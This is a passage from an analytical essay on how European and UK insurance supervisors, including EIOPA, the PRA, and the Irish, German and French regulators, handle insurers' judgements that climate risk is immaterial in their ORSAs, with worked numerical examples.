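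EIOPA accepted part of this. The final Opinion put its concessions on precision and frequency under a separate heading and added permission for insurers to start with a largely qualitative analysis. EIOPA kept the long horizon because insurers are supposed to use the scenarios to test their strategy and need not treat them as forecasts.

AMICE's position has two further problems. Even a horizon of five to ten years is about twice as long as the three to five years that insurers commonly used in their ORSAs, so on AMICE's own figures many of them were not looking far enough ahead. The argument also depends on change being gradual. AMICE made an exception for a "global cascade of tipping points", but losses can also jump after much less extreme events, as German insurers learned from the floods of 2002.

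AMICE's broadest claim was that private insurers had adapted to new technology, military conflict and the collapse of communism, and that nothing suggested climate change would be different. The industry as a whole has a good record, but an ORSA concerns one company, and some companies can fail even when the industry adapts.

The argument resumed in 2022, when EIOPA produced its optional guidance with worked examples. EIOPA received 22 responses to the consultation, according to its *Feedback statement on comments received on the consultation paper* (2022). In *Insurers raise concerns about aspects of EIOPA’s climate change ORSA guidance* (2022), the federation Insurance Europe warned that the guidance could become a de facto standard, because supervisors might ask insurers to justify any departure from it. The federation also called the materiality process quite complex, since an insurer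 would need detailed data on its exposures and a framework for setting thresholds.

The complaint about data is reasonable, particularly for small firms. The one about justification is harder to accept, because if insurers may set their own thresholds, the main outside check on the result is the supervisor's ability to ask why they chose them.

Lowet (2022), a consultant and lobbyist on EU affairs, raised a legal objection in *Preserving the full meaning of the O in the ORSA*. In September 2021 the European Commission had proposed a new article to require climate scenario analysis. Lowet argued that if a new law was needed to make insurers do this, the existing law could not already require it, and EIOPA was acting before the law was in place. EIOPA would presumably reply that the general duty to assess all risks, short-term and long-term, has always included climate change.

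Solvency II required insurers to assess climate risk like any other risk, but did not specify two scenarios or particular temperatures. A supervisor could therefore tell an insurer that it had reasoned badly in finding the risk immaterial, but had a weaker legal basis for insisting that it use the scenarios.

### The second review

EIOPA said in the Opinion that it would start monitoring the results after two years. It ran the exercise in 2024 and reported the findings in its *Public statement on the monitoring exercise* (23 July 2025). The sample covered about 85% of the market but only about 26% of the firms.

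EIOPA reported "a clear and very positive shift". Most insurers in the sample now included climate scenarios in their ORSAs and considered both physical and transition risk. Many used quantitative methods. A growing number of insurers connected the analysis to actions management would take, and boards increasingly considered the results in their strategy. Many insurers used scenarios from the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and supervisors, while others made their own assumptions.

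The 2019 and 2024 figures are not quite comparable, because the first review covered three-quarters of all insurers and so included many small ones, which were probably less likely to have run scenarios. A rough calculation suggests that leaving out small firms does not explain the whole improvement. If 1,682 firms were three-quarters of the total, there were about 2,240 insurers, and the later sample, at 26%, would be about 580. Even if all 219 firms that mentioned climate scenarios in 2019 had been among those 580, only 38% of the group would have mentioned them then, against "most" in 2024. The calculation ignores the quarter of insurers that the first review did not cover, but the gap is large enough to suggest a real change.

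The size of the change is harder to determine because EIOPA did not publish a percentage, and its two accounts differ slightly. In the public statement, EIOPA reported that most insurers include climate change *scenarios*. In a news item from the same day, EIOPA (2025) wrote that most include climate change *risk assessments* and that insurers were making greater use of scenario analysis. EIOPA's caveat about the 13% concerned this same difference, since many supervisors had counted assessments and mere mentions as scenarios.

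Progress on long horizons was also limited. In the public statement, EIOPA reported that many insurers still found it difficult to look beyond the usual ORSA horizon, because of missing data, uncertain models and a poor fit with business planning. Insurers had given almost the same reasons for their 2019 assessments. EIOPA has tried to help with the data, and its *Managing climate risk while balancing calls for regulatory simplification* (2025) mentions workshops and an application that makes an open-source catastrophe model easier to use. As such tools improve, missing data becomes a less convincing reason for leaving out physical risk.

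Neither of EIOPA's reviews includes a count of the insurers that judged climate risk immaterial or an assessment of their explanations, so the reviews don't show whether such findings have become rarer. An increase might even be a good sign. If an insurer that said nothing about climate risk in 2019 now explains why it considers the risk immaterial, its supervisor can check that reasoning.

### What the different answers prove

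EIOPA's most important finding was that insurers' approaches to materiality varied widely. The results also differed between countries, in several cases despite comparable exposures. EIOPA concluded that differences in insurers' risk profiles did not seem to fully justify the variation. It suggested that insurers with similar exposures might be using different thresholds, methods or "levels of ambition", and that poor data had most probably contributed. It said it needed to do more work to understand the causes and asked national supervisors to follow up.

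EIOPA compared countries, so it did not show that two matched insurers had reached opposite conclusions. National differences may have legitimate causes that a measure of exposure would miss. For example, one country may have a public scheme that absorbs part of the flood losses, while insurers in the next country bear them in full. A materiality screen also turns a gradual quantity into a yes or a no, so if most insurers in one country are slightly above their thresholds and most in another are slightly below, a small difference in exposure will look like a large difference in judgement.

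Chance could also explain some of the variation. About 580 firms across thirty countries is roughly 20 per country. If two countries each had 20 identical insurers, and each insurer was as likely as not to find climate risk material, one country could easily report 40% and the other 60%. That would hardly be reassuring, because it would mean the answer depended on who happened to carry out the assessment.

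A large gap between two countries probably comes from something that the insurers in each country share, because individual quirks tend to average out across many insurers. The cause could be better flood data, a public catastrophe scheme or the supervisor. EIOPA found that national authorities were at different stages in supervising climate risk, and insurers may well find more risks material when they know that someone will read their reasoning. If so, the self-assessment depends partly on the quality of the outside check.

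EIOPA's finding supports the conclusion that an insurer's judgment of immateriality reflects its methods, and perhaps its supervisor, as well as its exposure. Outsiders who see only the judgment cannot separate these influences, which limits what they can learn from a self-assessment. The finding does not establish which countries are right. Some insurers may be dismissing a serious risk, and others may be calling a small risk material because that is easier to defend to a supervisor. Nor does it establish bad faith, since the property insurer in the worked example could reach either answer by making honest choices.

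EIOPA could find out more with fairly little effort by giving risk teams in several countries the same description of an invented insurer and comparing their answers. Any differences would come from judgement, because the exposure would be identical. Lowet mentions that EIOPA's 2022 guidance already uses mock life and non-life insurers, which could serve as the starting point.

### The firms outside the sample

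The 74% of insurers that the second review left out have about 15% of the market. On average, an insurer in the sample is about sixteen times as large as one outside it. The omission hardly matters for judging whether climate change could threaten the financial system, but it matters much more for judging whether insurers in general assess themselves properly. EIOPA acknowledged that it might need to do further work on the rest, particularly the smaller firms.

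The second review can establish little about insurers as a whole, because its sample covered only 26% of them. Most of the sample used climate scenarios, but if no other insurers did, the share of all insurers using them could be barely more than 13%, the upper limit in the first review. The true share is surely higher, since some small insurers will have followed EIOPA's guidance, but the second review provides no evidence of how many.

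Many small insurers may be right to judge climate risk immaterial, like the legal-expenses insurer in the worked example. EIOPA observed in 2021 that small insurers often work in only a few local markets, which makes their climate analysis simpler. But this concentration also makes them more vulnerable, because a company with all its customers in one river valley cannot offset a bad flood with premiums from elsewhere. In its grid of examples, EIOPA notes that reinsurance could become prohibitively expensive for smaller insurers in certain markets. Small insurers also have the fewest staff to analyse climate risk, so they benefit most from quickly finding it immaterial.

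The amended Solvency II Directive will make this gap more important. From 30 January 2027, Article 45a will write the materiality screen into law, but insurers will still make the first judgement. This answers Lowet's objection, although later than the 2025 or 2026 that she expected. The Commission's proposal exempted firms with a low risk profile from the scenarios, while the final version exempts small and non-complex insurers. For them the screen will be the only climate analysis that Article 45a requires, and the 2024 exercise provides the least evidence about them. In September 2025 EIOPA saw room to strengthen its ORSA guidance on long-term climate scenarios, but seven months later it proposed shortening the general ORSA guidelines.

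## The UK regulator's findings and its 2025 expectations

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) told UK insurers what it expected them to do about climate risk in April 2019, two years before EIOPA published its Opinion. The PRA is the part of the Bank of England that supervises UK banks and insurers, and *Enhancing banks’ and insurers’ approaches to managing the financial risks* (2019), known as SS3/19, sets the same expectations for both. An expectation is weaker than a rule, and describes what supervisors will look for when they judge how well a firm manages its risks.

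Like EIOPA, the PRA lets each firm decide whether climate risk is material. But it expects more work from firms before they decide than EIOPA does, and since December 2025 it has expected less explanation of the decision from insurers.

### From the 2019 statement to active supervision

In 2019 the PRA told firms to use scenario analysis and stress tests to identify their climate risks, whereas EIOPA later limited its two long-term scenarios to insurers that had already found a material exposure. The PRA also wanted a short-term assessment covering the firm's business plan and a longer one with a horizon "in the order of decades". It described the longer assessment as a qualitative exercise to inform strategy and did not ask for a precise forecast.

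This had a weak point, because elsewhere in SS3/19 the PRA asked for scenario analysis only "where proportionate", which it judged by the nature, scale and complexity of a firm's business. A small insurer with simple policies could have concluded that it didn't need to do the analysis, even if most of its customers were beside one river.

The PRA also required the ORSA to include, at a minimum, all material exposures to climate risk and an assessment of how the firm had determined them. This requirement is less clear for an insurer that found no material exposure, but the natural reading is that the insurer should show how it had looked for one.

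Firms had more than two years to comply. In July 2020 Sam Woods, the PRA's chief executive, wrote that they should fully embed their approaches by the end of 2021. Supervisors began holding firms to the expectations in January 2022.

### What the supervisors found

In October 2022 the PRA wrote to the chief executives of banks and insurers about how they were managing climate-related financial risk. In the letter, *Thematic feedback on the PRA’s supervision of climate-related financial risk*, Woods (2022) reported that firms had taken concrete steps, especially on governance, but that all of them had further to go. The letter usually treats the two industries together, so it does not show how common any fault was among insurers alone.

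One criticism concerned the public reports in which firms must disclose material risks, which are Pillar 3 disclosures for banks and the solvency and financial condition report for insurers. Woods found that many firms that disclosed no material climate risks in these documents did not indicate why they considered the risks immaterial, though he did not say how many. He did not claim that these firms had failed to assess the risk, or that their ORSAs, which are not public, lacked an explanation. He also noted that firms generally put their main climate disclosures in an annual report or a separate climate report, so some of the missing reasons may have been there. Even so, someone reading only the solvency report could not tell whether such a firm had examined its climate risk and found it small or had never looked.

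Woods also said that most firms did not give enough context for a reader to fully understand their analysis of whether they held adequate capital against material climate exposures. They often wrote very little about the type of model, the assumptions or the uncertainty. These firms had done an analysis but explained it badly, so the finding is not evidence that most firms had dismissed the risk. Woods was willing to accept that a firm held no capital specifically for climate risk, and he praised firms that could explain their decision either way.

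Woods was less patient with firms that still cited missing data as an obstacle to forming a view of their risks. In the meantime, he wanted them to use "appropriately conservative" proxies, which are stand-in figures such as the average flood risk of a district when a firm does not know a building's exact address. Firms that had made too little progress could expect to have to produce a roadmap, and the PRA might use its other supervisory powers if that was not enough.

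In January 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) reported on firms' progress in its Climate Change Adaptation Report, and in April it proposed to replace SS3/19 in a consultation paper, *CP10/25* (2025). The paper's bluntest finding on materiality is that many firms did not consider climate risk to be material, "yet this conclusion is not based on an adequate assessment" of their exposures. The sentence appears under the heading of banks' practices, and the PRA did not make the same claim about insurers.

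The PRA's criticisms of insurers were milder. Most insurers ran several climate scenarios over different time horizons and included the results in their ORSAs, but showed limited evidence of using them to make decisions. General insurers, which sell cover such as property insurance, tended to look at physical and litigation risk and very rarely considered how transition risk would affect their underwriting or investments. Many insurers ignored extreme outcomes in their scenarios. The PRA also said that insurers sometimes underestimated the impact of climate change and that their ORSAs did not always examine it in enough depth.

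Omissions like these tend to make a materiality screen understate the risk. An insurer that never examines its bonds cannot add a fall in their value to its extra claims, and in the worked example the risk was material because of the two losses combined.

The PRA also reported, without limiting the finding to banks, that some firms relied on inadequate scenarios or on bought-in models whose assumptions they did not understand. In some cases this led to "poorly supported conclusions" that climate risks were immaterial. Running a scenario therefore does not guarantee a sound judgement of materiality. A poor scenario may even be worse than none, because the firm can cite it to support its conclusion.

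### Why a firm might stop looking too early

A panel that advises the PRA on cost-benefit analysis reasonably asked why the proposals were needed, since a profit-seeking firm should want to know about climate risks to its profits without a regulator's help. The PRA replied that firms lack information, partly because past losses are a poor guide to a changing climate, and that the worst effects are far enough away to feel less urgent than other business. It added that competition discourages better analysis, because a firm that pays for it now has higher costs than rivals that do not, even if every firm would eventually gain from paying.

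The PRA's estimates give a rough idea of how much an insurer could save by finding climate risk immaterial. A firm without material climate risk pays once to establish that and has no ongoing cost. The PRA estimated that its proposals would cost an average small insurer (one with total assets below £20bn) £50,000 a year over ten years, of which £40,000 was ongoing. A finding of immateriality would remove that £40,000, or £120,000 of the £270,000 annual cost for a large insurer.

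These sums are small for companies of that size, and few boards seem likely to dismiss a serious risk to save so little. The savings might still influence a busy risk team that has to decide which of twenty topics to drop.

An insurer that finds the risk material may face larger costs. The PRA said that some firms might hold more capital against climate risks once they had identified them. An insurer that uses the standard formula for its Solvency Capital Requirement may also have to build an internal model if climate risk is material and the formula does not reflect it well enough. The ORSA sets no capital requirement, but what an insurer writes in it can lead to discussions that result in one.

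Nobody outside the firms seems to know how many will take the cheaper route of judging climate risk immaterial. For its total cost estimate, the PRA assumed that all 407 firms in scope, including 231 insurers, would find the risk material. It said this was a deliberate upper bound and that some firms would probably find otherwise, but did not estimate how many.

### Scenarios before the decision

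The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Supervisory statement 5/25* (2025), or SS5/25, sets out the new expectations, which took effect on 3 December 2025 and completely replace SS3/19. It is listed as SS4/25 on the web page of the accompanying policy statement. The regulator expects every firm to follow two steps.

In step 1, the firm identifies its climate risks and works out how they could affect its business over relevant periods and under different climate scenarios. It should support this work with scenario analysis that includes a reverse stress test or a "scenario-based sensitivity analysis", in which the firm varies its main assumptions to see how much the result changes. The scenarios can be simple at this stage, and a written account of a possible future with figures based on expert judgement may be enough. The board then reviews and agrees the material risks, and the firm records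 them in its risk register with a date for the next review.

In step 2, the firm matches its response to the level of risk it found. A heavily exposed firm invests more in monitoring and managing the risk and develops more detailed scenarios, while a firm with little exposure can use simpler tools and rougher data.

Under EIOPA's Opinion, an insurer gathers evidence on its exposures, decides whether they are material, and runs long-term scenarios only if they are. The PRA expects a rough scenario before that decision and a better one after it. A careful insurer would probably reach much the same conclusion under either system, since EIOPA also warned against looking only at places that are at risk today. The PRA's order makes more difference to a careless insurer, because the insurer has to consider the future before deciding whether the risk is material. Under EIOPA's order, it can dismiss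 a risk based on evidence about the present and never run the analysis that might have changed its decision.

The property insurer from the worked example shows what step 1 can add. With growth of 2% a year, its extra net claims after thirty years were €16.2m, below its threshold of €25m. A sensitivity analysis would ask what happens if claims grow by 3% instead:

€20m × (1.03³⁰ − 1) = €28.5m

The risk is now material, so the finding depends on a growth rate that nobody knows to within one percentage point. The risk would also become material at the original 2% if reinsurers' share of claims fell from 67% to below about 59%.

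The result depends heavily on the period the board chooses. The table shows how fast weather claims would have to grow each year for the extra net claims to reach €25m.

| Years ahead | Annual growth in claims that makes the risk material |
|---|---|
| 3 | 31% |
| 10 | 8.4% |
| 30 | 2.7% |

A board that looks three years ahead will never reach a figure near 31%, however much it varies its assumptions. It can do the sensitivity analysis the PRA asks for and still learn almost nothing about whether the risk is material.

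In the draft, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) wanted all firms to run reverse stress tests. *PS25/25* (2025), its reply to the consultation, explains why it dropped this requirement. Thirteen respondents commented on the tests. Some argued that scenarios severe enough to bankrupt a firm through climate change alone would not be informative, and some thought the tests too expensive for what they offered. The PRA accepted that the tests might not be useful or proportionate for every firm and let firms choose between the two methods.

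The change was reasonable, at least for the purpose of screening. To lose all its €500m of own funds in one year, the invented insurer would need something like two €200m floods with no reinsurance and a fall of more than 80% in the value of its carbon-intensive bonds. Its board would learn that climate change is unlikely to destroy the company next year. But a risk can be material long before it threatens the company's survival, and a test that starts from failure does not cover those smaller losses. For a materiality screen, it would be better to start from the firm's own materiality threshold and work out what would have to happen to reach it, as in the table. The PRA came close to suggesting this when it noted that reverse stress tests can help firms "test the boundary of risk materiality".

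### Small firms and the single scenario

In the EU, the amended Solvency II Directive will exempt small and non-complex insurers from climate scenarios even if their exposure is material. The PRA makes no such exemption. It reasons that firms of any size may be significantly exposed, depending mainly on their business model and geographic concentration. A small firm with a material risk can use simpler tools if it understands their limits and interprets the results prudently.

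The smallest version of the exercise may be too small, however. The PRA says that small firms and those with lower exposure would assess the effect of "a plausible future climate scenario" and run a sensitivity analysis. In the PRA's account of climate risk, physical risk grows if emissions continue and transition risk grows if governments and companies cut them, so a single scenario can easily miss one of the two. The invented insurer would see rising flood claims and stable bond prices if it chose a future with little climate policy, and stable flood claims and falling bond prices if it chose one with rapid cuts in emissions. It could call the result immaterial in both cases.

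The danger for that insurer is that both losses occur. In 2019 the PRA warned that action that was "too little, too late" could cause the most severe risks for banks and insurers. The new statement asks for scenarios with different combinations of transition and physical risk, and a good supervisor would hold small firms to this. But a firm that read only the paragraph on small firms could think one convenient scenario was enough.

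The PRA expects a firm that cannot carry out appropriate scenario analysis, or has decided not to develop advanced methods, to show another way of understanding its future climate risks. This is sensible for a firm with very simple business, such as the legal-expenses insurer in the worked example, but it means that the PRA's strongest safeguard, scenario analysis before the decision on materiality, does not cover every firm.

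### How far ahead to look, and when to look again

SS3/19 gave firms a horizon measured in decades. In SS5/25 the PRA instead lists factors that should determine how far ahead a firm looks: the effect of market expectations on asset values, how long the firm will hold its investments, how long it would need to adapt its business model, the risk that its counterparties cannot refinance their debts, and how long it will take to pay off its insurance liabilities.

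The list suits a life insurer well, since one that has promised pensions for thirty years has to look about thirty years ahead. For a property insurer with one-year policies and short-dated bonds, most of the factors point to a short horizon, which would make the screen easy to pass. The exception is the time the insurer would need to adapt. If it would take ten years to replace its customers in a flood-prone region, the board should look at least that far ahead, even if its policies last one year. The PRA separately expects insurers to manage risks to their business models over several horizons, so an insurer should look beyond the next renewal date.

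Some respondents complained that long scenarios do not help with underwriting decisions, which insurers revisit every year. The PRA answered that a risk beyond the planning period can still affect what a firm should do now. It also pointed out that prices can move long before the events that investors fear. A firm may record a loss within one to five years because investors have changed their expectations for the following thirty years. This second effect is much more urgent for the life insurer in the worked example, which could lose €90m if its carbon-intensive bonds fell by 15%.

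A board's finding can also be right when it is made and wrong three years later. The PRA expects the board to set a regular date for reviewing its assessment and a list of "trigger criteria" that would bring the review forward, but it gives no examples of these criteria. The invented insurer could base them on its own sensitivity results. For example, it could reopen the question if weather claims grew faster than 2.7% a year for several years, or if its reinsurers' share of claims approached 59%. Setting such triggers would require the board to state in advance what would change its mind, which is a good test of whether it has thought about the question.

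The PRA attaches the triggers to the board's review of the material risks in the register, and firms do not have to enter risks that they consider immaterial. A board that has found no material climate risks could therefore believe that it has no triggers to set. Elsewhere the PRA expects periodic reviews to ensure that "no material risks go unrecognised", so it presumably wants firms to revisit findings of immateriality too. The PRA could easily have said that every such finding needs a trigger, and these are the findings most likely to be forgotten.

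### The reasons stay with the firm

Under the Opinion, an EU insurer that finds climate risk immaterial explains why in its report to the supervisor, but a UK insurer does not have to. One respondent asked whether an insurer had to justify leaving climate scenarios out of its ORSA, and the PRA replied that it did not expect the ORSA to include an explanation of immaterial risks. In SS5/25 the PRA still expects firms to be "in a position to evidence or explain" their judgements in discussions with supervisors, who may ask for the evidence and the basis for any exclusion.

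This is weaker than the 2019 expectation, under which the ORSA had to include an assessment of how the firm had determined its material exposures. The PRA has kept that minimum for banks' equivalent assessment but left it out of the paragraphs on the ORSA. Even banks have to produce evidence that a risk is immaterial only if their supervisor asks for it.

The change creates an odd imbalance within the ORSA, because an insurer that judges climate risk immaterial can leave out the analysis expected of one that accepts a material risk. An insurer that accepts a material climate risk has to explain why it considered that appropriate. It should include climate scenarios detailed enough to cover its particular risks, from flooding to the failure of a borrower, and consider the damage its investments or past underwriting could do to its reputation. It should describe the actions it would take, such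 as reducing flood cover, and the events that would trigger them, in enough detail for the PRA to judge whether they are reasonable. It should also be careful about assuming that reinsurance will be available at a good price, because other insurers may be trying to buy it at the same time.

An insurer that treats climate risk as material and plans to manage it by raising its prices every year has to set out that plan, and the PRA can examine whether customers and reinsurers would accept it. If the insurer instead uses its ability to reprice as a reason to judge the risk immaterial, the argument stays in its files and gets less scrutiny, even though this is the weaker use of the argument.

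One argument for the PRA's approach is that supervisors already receive a great deal of paper, and a standard paragraph on immateriality in every ORSA might be worthless. EIOPA's system doesn't guarantee good explanations either, since it sets no standard for them. A supervisor who asks for evidence can follow up a weak answer, which may reveal more than a paragraph copied from year to year. But an explanation kept on file is useful only if someone asks to see it, and including it in a report would at least ensure that the supervisor receives it.

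Public reports, the subject of Woods's complaint in 2022, may partly make up for this. In 2019 the PRA wrote that firms "should consider disclosing" how they had assessed whether climate risks were material, and in 2025 it wrote that they "should disclose" how they had done so. Read literally, the new wording means outsiders should learn how a firm reached an immateriality finding even though its ORSA need not explain it. But the PRA said in its reply to the consultation that its approach introduced no new disclosure expectations, so firms could reasonably think that nothing had changed.

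### What the PRA declined to do

The PRA received 59 responses to the consultation, and no respondent challenged the case for action. Eighteen commented on the definition of materiality. Many wanted guidance on how to apply thresholds, especially for smaller firms, while others wanted firms to decide for themselves. Several asked how much documentation a finding of immateriality would need. The PRA set no threshold and left the decision to firms' judgement, asking only that their assessments be reasonable, proportionate and subject to appropriate governance.

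The PRA wanted firms to be able to tailor their response to their own risks, which is a good argument against a single threshold. A figure such as 5% of own funds would be too high for some firms and too low for others, and a firm could stay below it by splitting a risk into parts. But the PRA could have asked each firm to choose its own threshold, write it down before seeing any results, and explain later changes. It does something similar for clients, borrowers and policyholders, where firms have to define and document how they decide who needs an individual climate assessment. For the main finding, it asks for methods, assumptions and data in enough detail "to allow for effective challenge". A supervisor could reasonably take that to include the threshold, but an explicit request would have been better, particularly as the PRA expects firms' thresholds to change over time.

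Another group of 22 responses was about applying the expectations proportionately. Respondents suggested that the PRA identify the minimum actions it wanted, and several asked for case studies. The PRA refused to set minimum expectations because they would conflict with its principles-based approach and reduce firms' flexibility. Yet it expects all firms to use scenario-based sensitivity analysis and describes what small or lightly exposed firms would do, which in effect sets a minimum. Calling it a minimum would have helped small firms, which have the fewest staff to work out what a long document requires of them, and the PRA would have lost little flexibility.

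The PRA declined to add case studies because, it said, they could quickly go out of date and best practice varies between firms. Examples that depend on climate models or current policy do go out of date quickly, but examples about reasoning are less likely to. The difference between claims before and after reinsurance, or between two losses taken separately and together, will be the same in 2040. The PRA also plans to work on case studies with the Climate Financial Risk Forum, an industry group that it founded with another UK regulator, and those would go out of date just as quickly. A more convincing reason is the one Insurance Europe gave about EIOPA's guidance, that examples from a regulator tend to become the standard that firms must justify departing from.

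The PRA also dropped its call for conservative proxies, which Woods had made in 2022 and the consultation paper had repeated. Firms with inadequate data now need only choose "appropriate" proxies and keep their weaknesses in mind. The PRA agreed with respondents on this point but gave little explanation. A reasonable argument for the change is that if a firm makes every uncertain input pessimistic, the errors accumulate, and the result may be too extreme to use for setting prices or deciding where to do business.

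For the materiality screen, though, pessimism is useful, because only risks judged material get the further analysis that could correct a mistake. Suppose the invented insurer cannot tell whether its claims will grow by 2% or 3% a year. If it chooses 2% as "appropriate", the inquiry ends, whereas the conservative choice of 3% leads to more analysis. The PRA could have kept conservative proxies for step 1 and allowed best estimates afterwards. It still expects insurers to underwrite and invest more prudently when they cannot assess a risk reliably, but that applies to decisions about what business to take on, which come after the screen.

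Twenty respondents wanted the PRA to cover the harm that firms do to the climate as well as the harm that climate change does to firms. The PRA declined because its job is to keep firms sound and protect policyholders.

### The internal reviews

Firms had until 3 June 2026 to compare themselves with the new expectations and plan how to close any gaps. Several had asked for twelve months instead of six, partly because they feared they would have to close the gaps by the deadline. The PRA explained that they would not, although their timetables for doing so should be "credible and ambitious". Supervisors promised not to ask for evidence of these reviews before the deadline, but can now ask for it.

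The system now depends on how often supervisors ask questions. The PRA expected its proposals to create no new costs for itself, because clearer expectations would make supervision more efficient. That may be right for firms that already take climate risk seriously and want to know what to improve. It is more doubtful for firms that judge the risk immaterial, since a supervisor has to notice that something is missing before asking about it.

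Supervisors could start at little cost with the ORSA reports they already hold. SS5/25 says that insurers should include climate scenarios unless the impact is immaterial, so an insurer whose ORSA has none probably judged the risk immaterial, used another method that it considers adequate, or neglected the question. Supervisors could list these insurers and ask each one for its step 1 scenario, its threshold and the board's decision. An insurer that had followed the process could send the documents the same week.

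## What national insurance supervisors found

In 2024 the Central Bank of Ireland read the documents in which 29 insurers and reinsurers had assessed whether climate risk was material, and told the industry where the reasoning was weak. UK supervisors could now do roughly the same for all the firms they supervise. Supervisors in Germany and France have looked at related questions, such as how many insurers run climate scenarios and how much a changing climate could cost them.

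Few published figures cover insurers' findings that climate risk is immaterial. The Irish and German percentages count the insurers that analyse climate risk, so they do not show how many of the others had judged it immaterial. The supervisors have also written more about the quality of insurers' reasoning than about how often insurers gave each reason.

### How many insurers had looked

In May 2021, the Central Bank of Ireland published the results of a survey on climate and emerging risks, which 92 insurers and reinsurers had answered. Only 20% of them had fully built climate change into their risk management. Fewer than half ran any scenario analysis or stress test, and over half had no strategy, plan or policy for climate risk. The bank gave these figures in *Consultation Paper No 151 Guidance for (Re)Insurance Undertakings on Climate Change Risk* (2022), which proposed its guidance for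 insurers, and concluded that firms knew about the risk but most had not acted on it meaningfully.

Two-thirds of the firms had not included climate risk in their pricing, so they would probably charge more only after claims had gone up. That would weaken the repricing defence.

Only 25% of German insurers were using climate stress tests and scenario analysis at the end of 2021, according to *Fine-tuning climate scenarios* (2023) by BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor. The figure is best read as a starting point, because Koch (2022), in *Accounting for climate-change scenarios in the ORSA*, expected German insurers to consider such scenarios in their own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA) reports for the first time in 2022. BaFin followed up by asking the industry's pioneers how they ran the analysis. This was a good way to learn about methods, but the pioneers could not explain why the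 other 75% were not using them.

In *Considerable room for improvement*, BaFin staff members Auert-Bohlander, Buck and Wienstroer (2025) later described a study of the whole financial sector. The study found that many companies were addressing the physical risks of climate change but were still far from fully integrating them into their risk management. Because it covered far more than insurers, the study is a poor measure of insurers' progress since 2021.

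France's supervisor of banks and insurers, the ACPR, has twice found uneven practice among insurers. Its *Les assureurs français face au risque de changement climatique* (2019) described a small group of leaders, mixed practice among very small firms, and climate scenarios that still needed work. Its *Dérive sinistralité climatique et mesures d'adaptation* (2026) reports that a 2024 ACPR survey of how insurers had built sustainability risks into their governance and risk management again found that practice varied from firm to firm.

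National laws, flood data or public catastrophe schemes may explain some of the differences between countries that EIOPA reported. Insurers within France share all of these, so the variation among them must come from the firms. Some of it will reflect differences in what they insure, but the ACPR described how they managed the risk, and its 2019 distinction between leaders and other insurers suggests differences in effort.

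### What the Irish supervisors found in the reasoning

The Central Bank of Ireland first reviewed ORSAs in general. In 2021 it read those of insurers it ranks as high or medium-high impact, and it published the results in its *Insurance Newsletter* (2021). Many insurers stressed one risk at a time without properly considering how several might combine. In the worked example, testing the risks separately showed two smaller losses but missed a combined loss of €34.2m. Some reverse stress tests did not threaten either of the insurer's legal capital requirements, which defeats their purpose.

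Self-assessment does not always make a firm look stronger than it is. When the Central Bank compared some insurers' old forecasts with what had happened, it found that the insurers tended to overestimate the capital they would need and underestimate the own funds they would have. This caution may have been accidental, though, because the Central Bank suspected that the insurers had expected to sell more policies than they did, which would raise their forecast capital requirement. Supervisors can also check a three-year capital forecast after three years, but by the time they can check a thirty-year climate finding, the board members who made it will have retired.

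The Central Bank next reviewed how 39 life, non-life and reinsurance firms addressed climate change in their ORSAs. *Central Bank updates (Re)Insurers on Key Regulatory Developments in its September Industry* (2022), a summary by the law firm William Fry, lists the main observations. Insurers had to look at all their exposures, including secondary effects, consider the impact on their business model beyond the current planning period, and use the results in their planning and strategy. The Central Bank wanted firms to act on these points as soon as possible, in proportion to their risks, although its guidance was still a draft.

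The Central Bank of Ireland published the final guidance in March 2023, largely unchanged from the draft, according to Grant Thornton's *Guidance for (Re)Insurance Undertakings on Climate Change Risk*. According to A&L Goodbody's *Combatting climate risk* (2024), the bank reported six months later that few firms were carrying out the broad materiality assessment described in the guidance. Firms had had little time to adapt, so this result is weak evidence of how well the guidance works.

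The 2024 review is a better test. William Fry's *Central Bank Publishes Latest Insurance Newsletter* (2024) reports that the 29 firms ranged across the Central Bank's impact scale and that most had made efforts to meet the guidance. But the Central Bank still wanted insurers to reach clear conclusions and do more to challenge whether they were reasonable. Arthur Cox's *CBI Insurance Newsletter* (2024) adds that insurers needed to analyse indirect effects better. For example, a reinsurer that covers an insurer against storms may lose money because of climate change.

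Indirect effects were still a weakness when the Central Bank reviewed a new group of firms in 2025, according to William Fry's *Central Bank of Ireland Publishes Final Insurance Newsletter for 2025* (2025). The same weakness has now come up in three reviews of different samples, so it is probably common. This may be partly because each department of an insurer knows its own exposures, but nobody is responsible for the connections between them.

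Unlike EIOPA's Opinion, the Irish guidance has an insurer choose a baseline scenario before deciding whether climate risk is material. This scenario is the insurer's view of how climate change, policy and technology will develop. The insurer then works out how its business would fare in that future. The PRA adopted a similar order three years later.

However, a finding of immateriality can depend heavily on the choice of baseline. The invented property insurer's thirty-year finding, for example, would reverse if its baseline implied 3% growth in claims instead of 2%. The Central Bank expects an insurer with a material exposure to assess whether it needs further scenarios, but says only that an insurer without one "may wish to" consider alternatives. A firm that finds its exposure immaterial because its baseline is too mild is therefore under less pressure to try a harsher one. There is some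 reason for concern about this, because in its 2024 review the Central Bank asked firms to explain their choice of baseline in more detail and to consider the known limitations of certain public scenarios.

### Which reasons hold up

A short planning horizon is the weakest reason for calling climate risk immaterial, because the fact that an insurer plans three years ahead shows almost nothing about the risk. The Central Bank rejected this reasoning in 2022, when it told insurers to look beyond the planning period. In 2025 it wanted them to state separate conclusions for the short, medium and long term.

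Separate conclusions would make a real difference to the invented insurer. With claims growing by 2% a year, its extra net claims are:

| Irish horizon | Years ahead | Extra net claims in the year | Against the €25m threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short term | 10 | €4.4m | Immaterial |
| Medium term | 30 | €16.2m | Immaterial |
| Long term | 80 | €77.5m | Material |

The last figure deserves little weight, since no one knows what the company will be insuring in eighty years, and the Central Bank accepts exploratory, qualitative work that far ahead. But a board that sees all three rows can tell that its finding holds only for a limited time, which it could not learn from a single statement that the risk is immaterial.

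Short contracts are a better reason for judging climate risk immaterial, provided the insurer can actually raise its prices. The Central Bank does not reject this argument, but it expects an insurer that relies on future actions to test whether they are feasible. Its examples include testing whether customers will accept rising premiums and whether society will accept more risks that nobody will insure. A&L Goodbody cites some evidence on the second point, the Central Bank's estimate that about one in twenty buildings in Ireland already has difficulty getting flood insurance.

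French insurers relied on similar measures. In 2019, the ACPR found that they managed climate risk in their insurance business mainly through prices and policies on where they sold cover. It later ran a climate stress test and estimated that premiums would have to rise by 130% to 200% over thirty years to cover the losses (ACPR, 2024). A household that pays €400 a year would then pay between €920 and €1,200.

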